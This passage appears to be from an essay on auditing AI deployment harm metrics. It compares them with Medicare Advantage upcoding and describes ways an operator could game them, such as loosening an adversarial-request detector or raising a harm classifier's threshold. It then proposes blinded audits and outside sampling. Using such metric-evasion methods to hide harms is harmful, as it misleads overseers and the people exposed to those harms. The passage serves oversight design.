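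A fixed deduction is simpler but less fair. In 2024, Medicare Advantage payments were subject to a required 5.9% cut to offset plans' extra coding. That year, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was below 5.9%, while eight insurers coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare's level. Taking the same percentage off every AI deployment's expected harms would likewise penalise honest operators and leave the worst ones with an advantage.

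**Auditing relabelled requests** is the easiest way to catch the looser detector. Two-fifths of the requests it labels adversarial are ordinary, so a random sample of 100 such requests would contain about 40 ordinary ones. The auditors should judge baseline and current requests mixed together, without knowing which are which, so that they don't mistake a change in their own standards for a change in the detector. Running the old detector on the current month's requests would also reveal the change quickly, because it would label 3% of them adversarial instead of 5%.

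A company with hundreds of deployments can't audit them all closely. Medicare has the same problem, and its audits check a small sample of members for each insurance contract. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* proposes ranking contracts by coding intensity to decide which to audit first. An AI company could start with the deployments whose recorded adversarial share has risen most.

**Outside access to samples** is the only one of these defences that can reveal harms the operator has stopped counting. If the operator raises its harm classifier's threshold so that sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, the counted harms and the ratio both fall by a third. Outside reviewers could find the missing harms by checking responses directly against the registered policy. Because harms are rare, reviewers would have to oversample risky responses, so they would need the operator's risk scores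 as well as its logs. They would also have to draw the sample themselves, from traffic that still includes banned accounts and any deployments the operator left out of its ratio.
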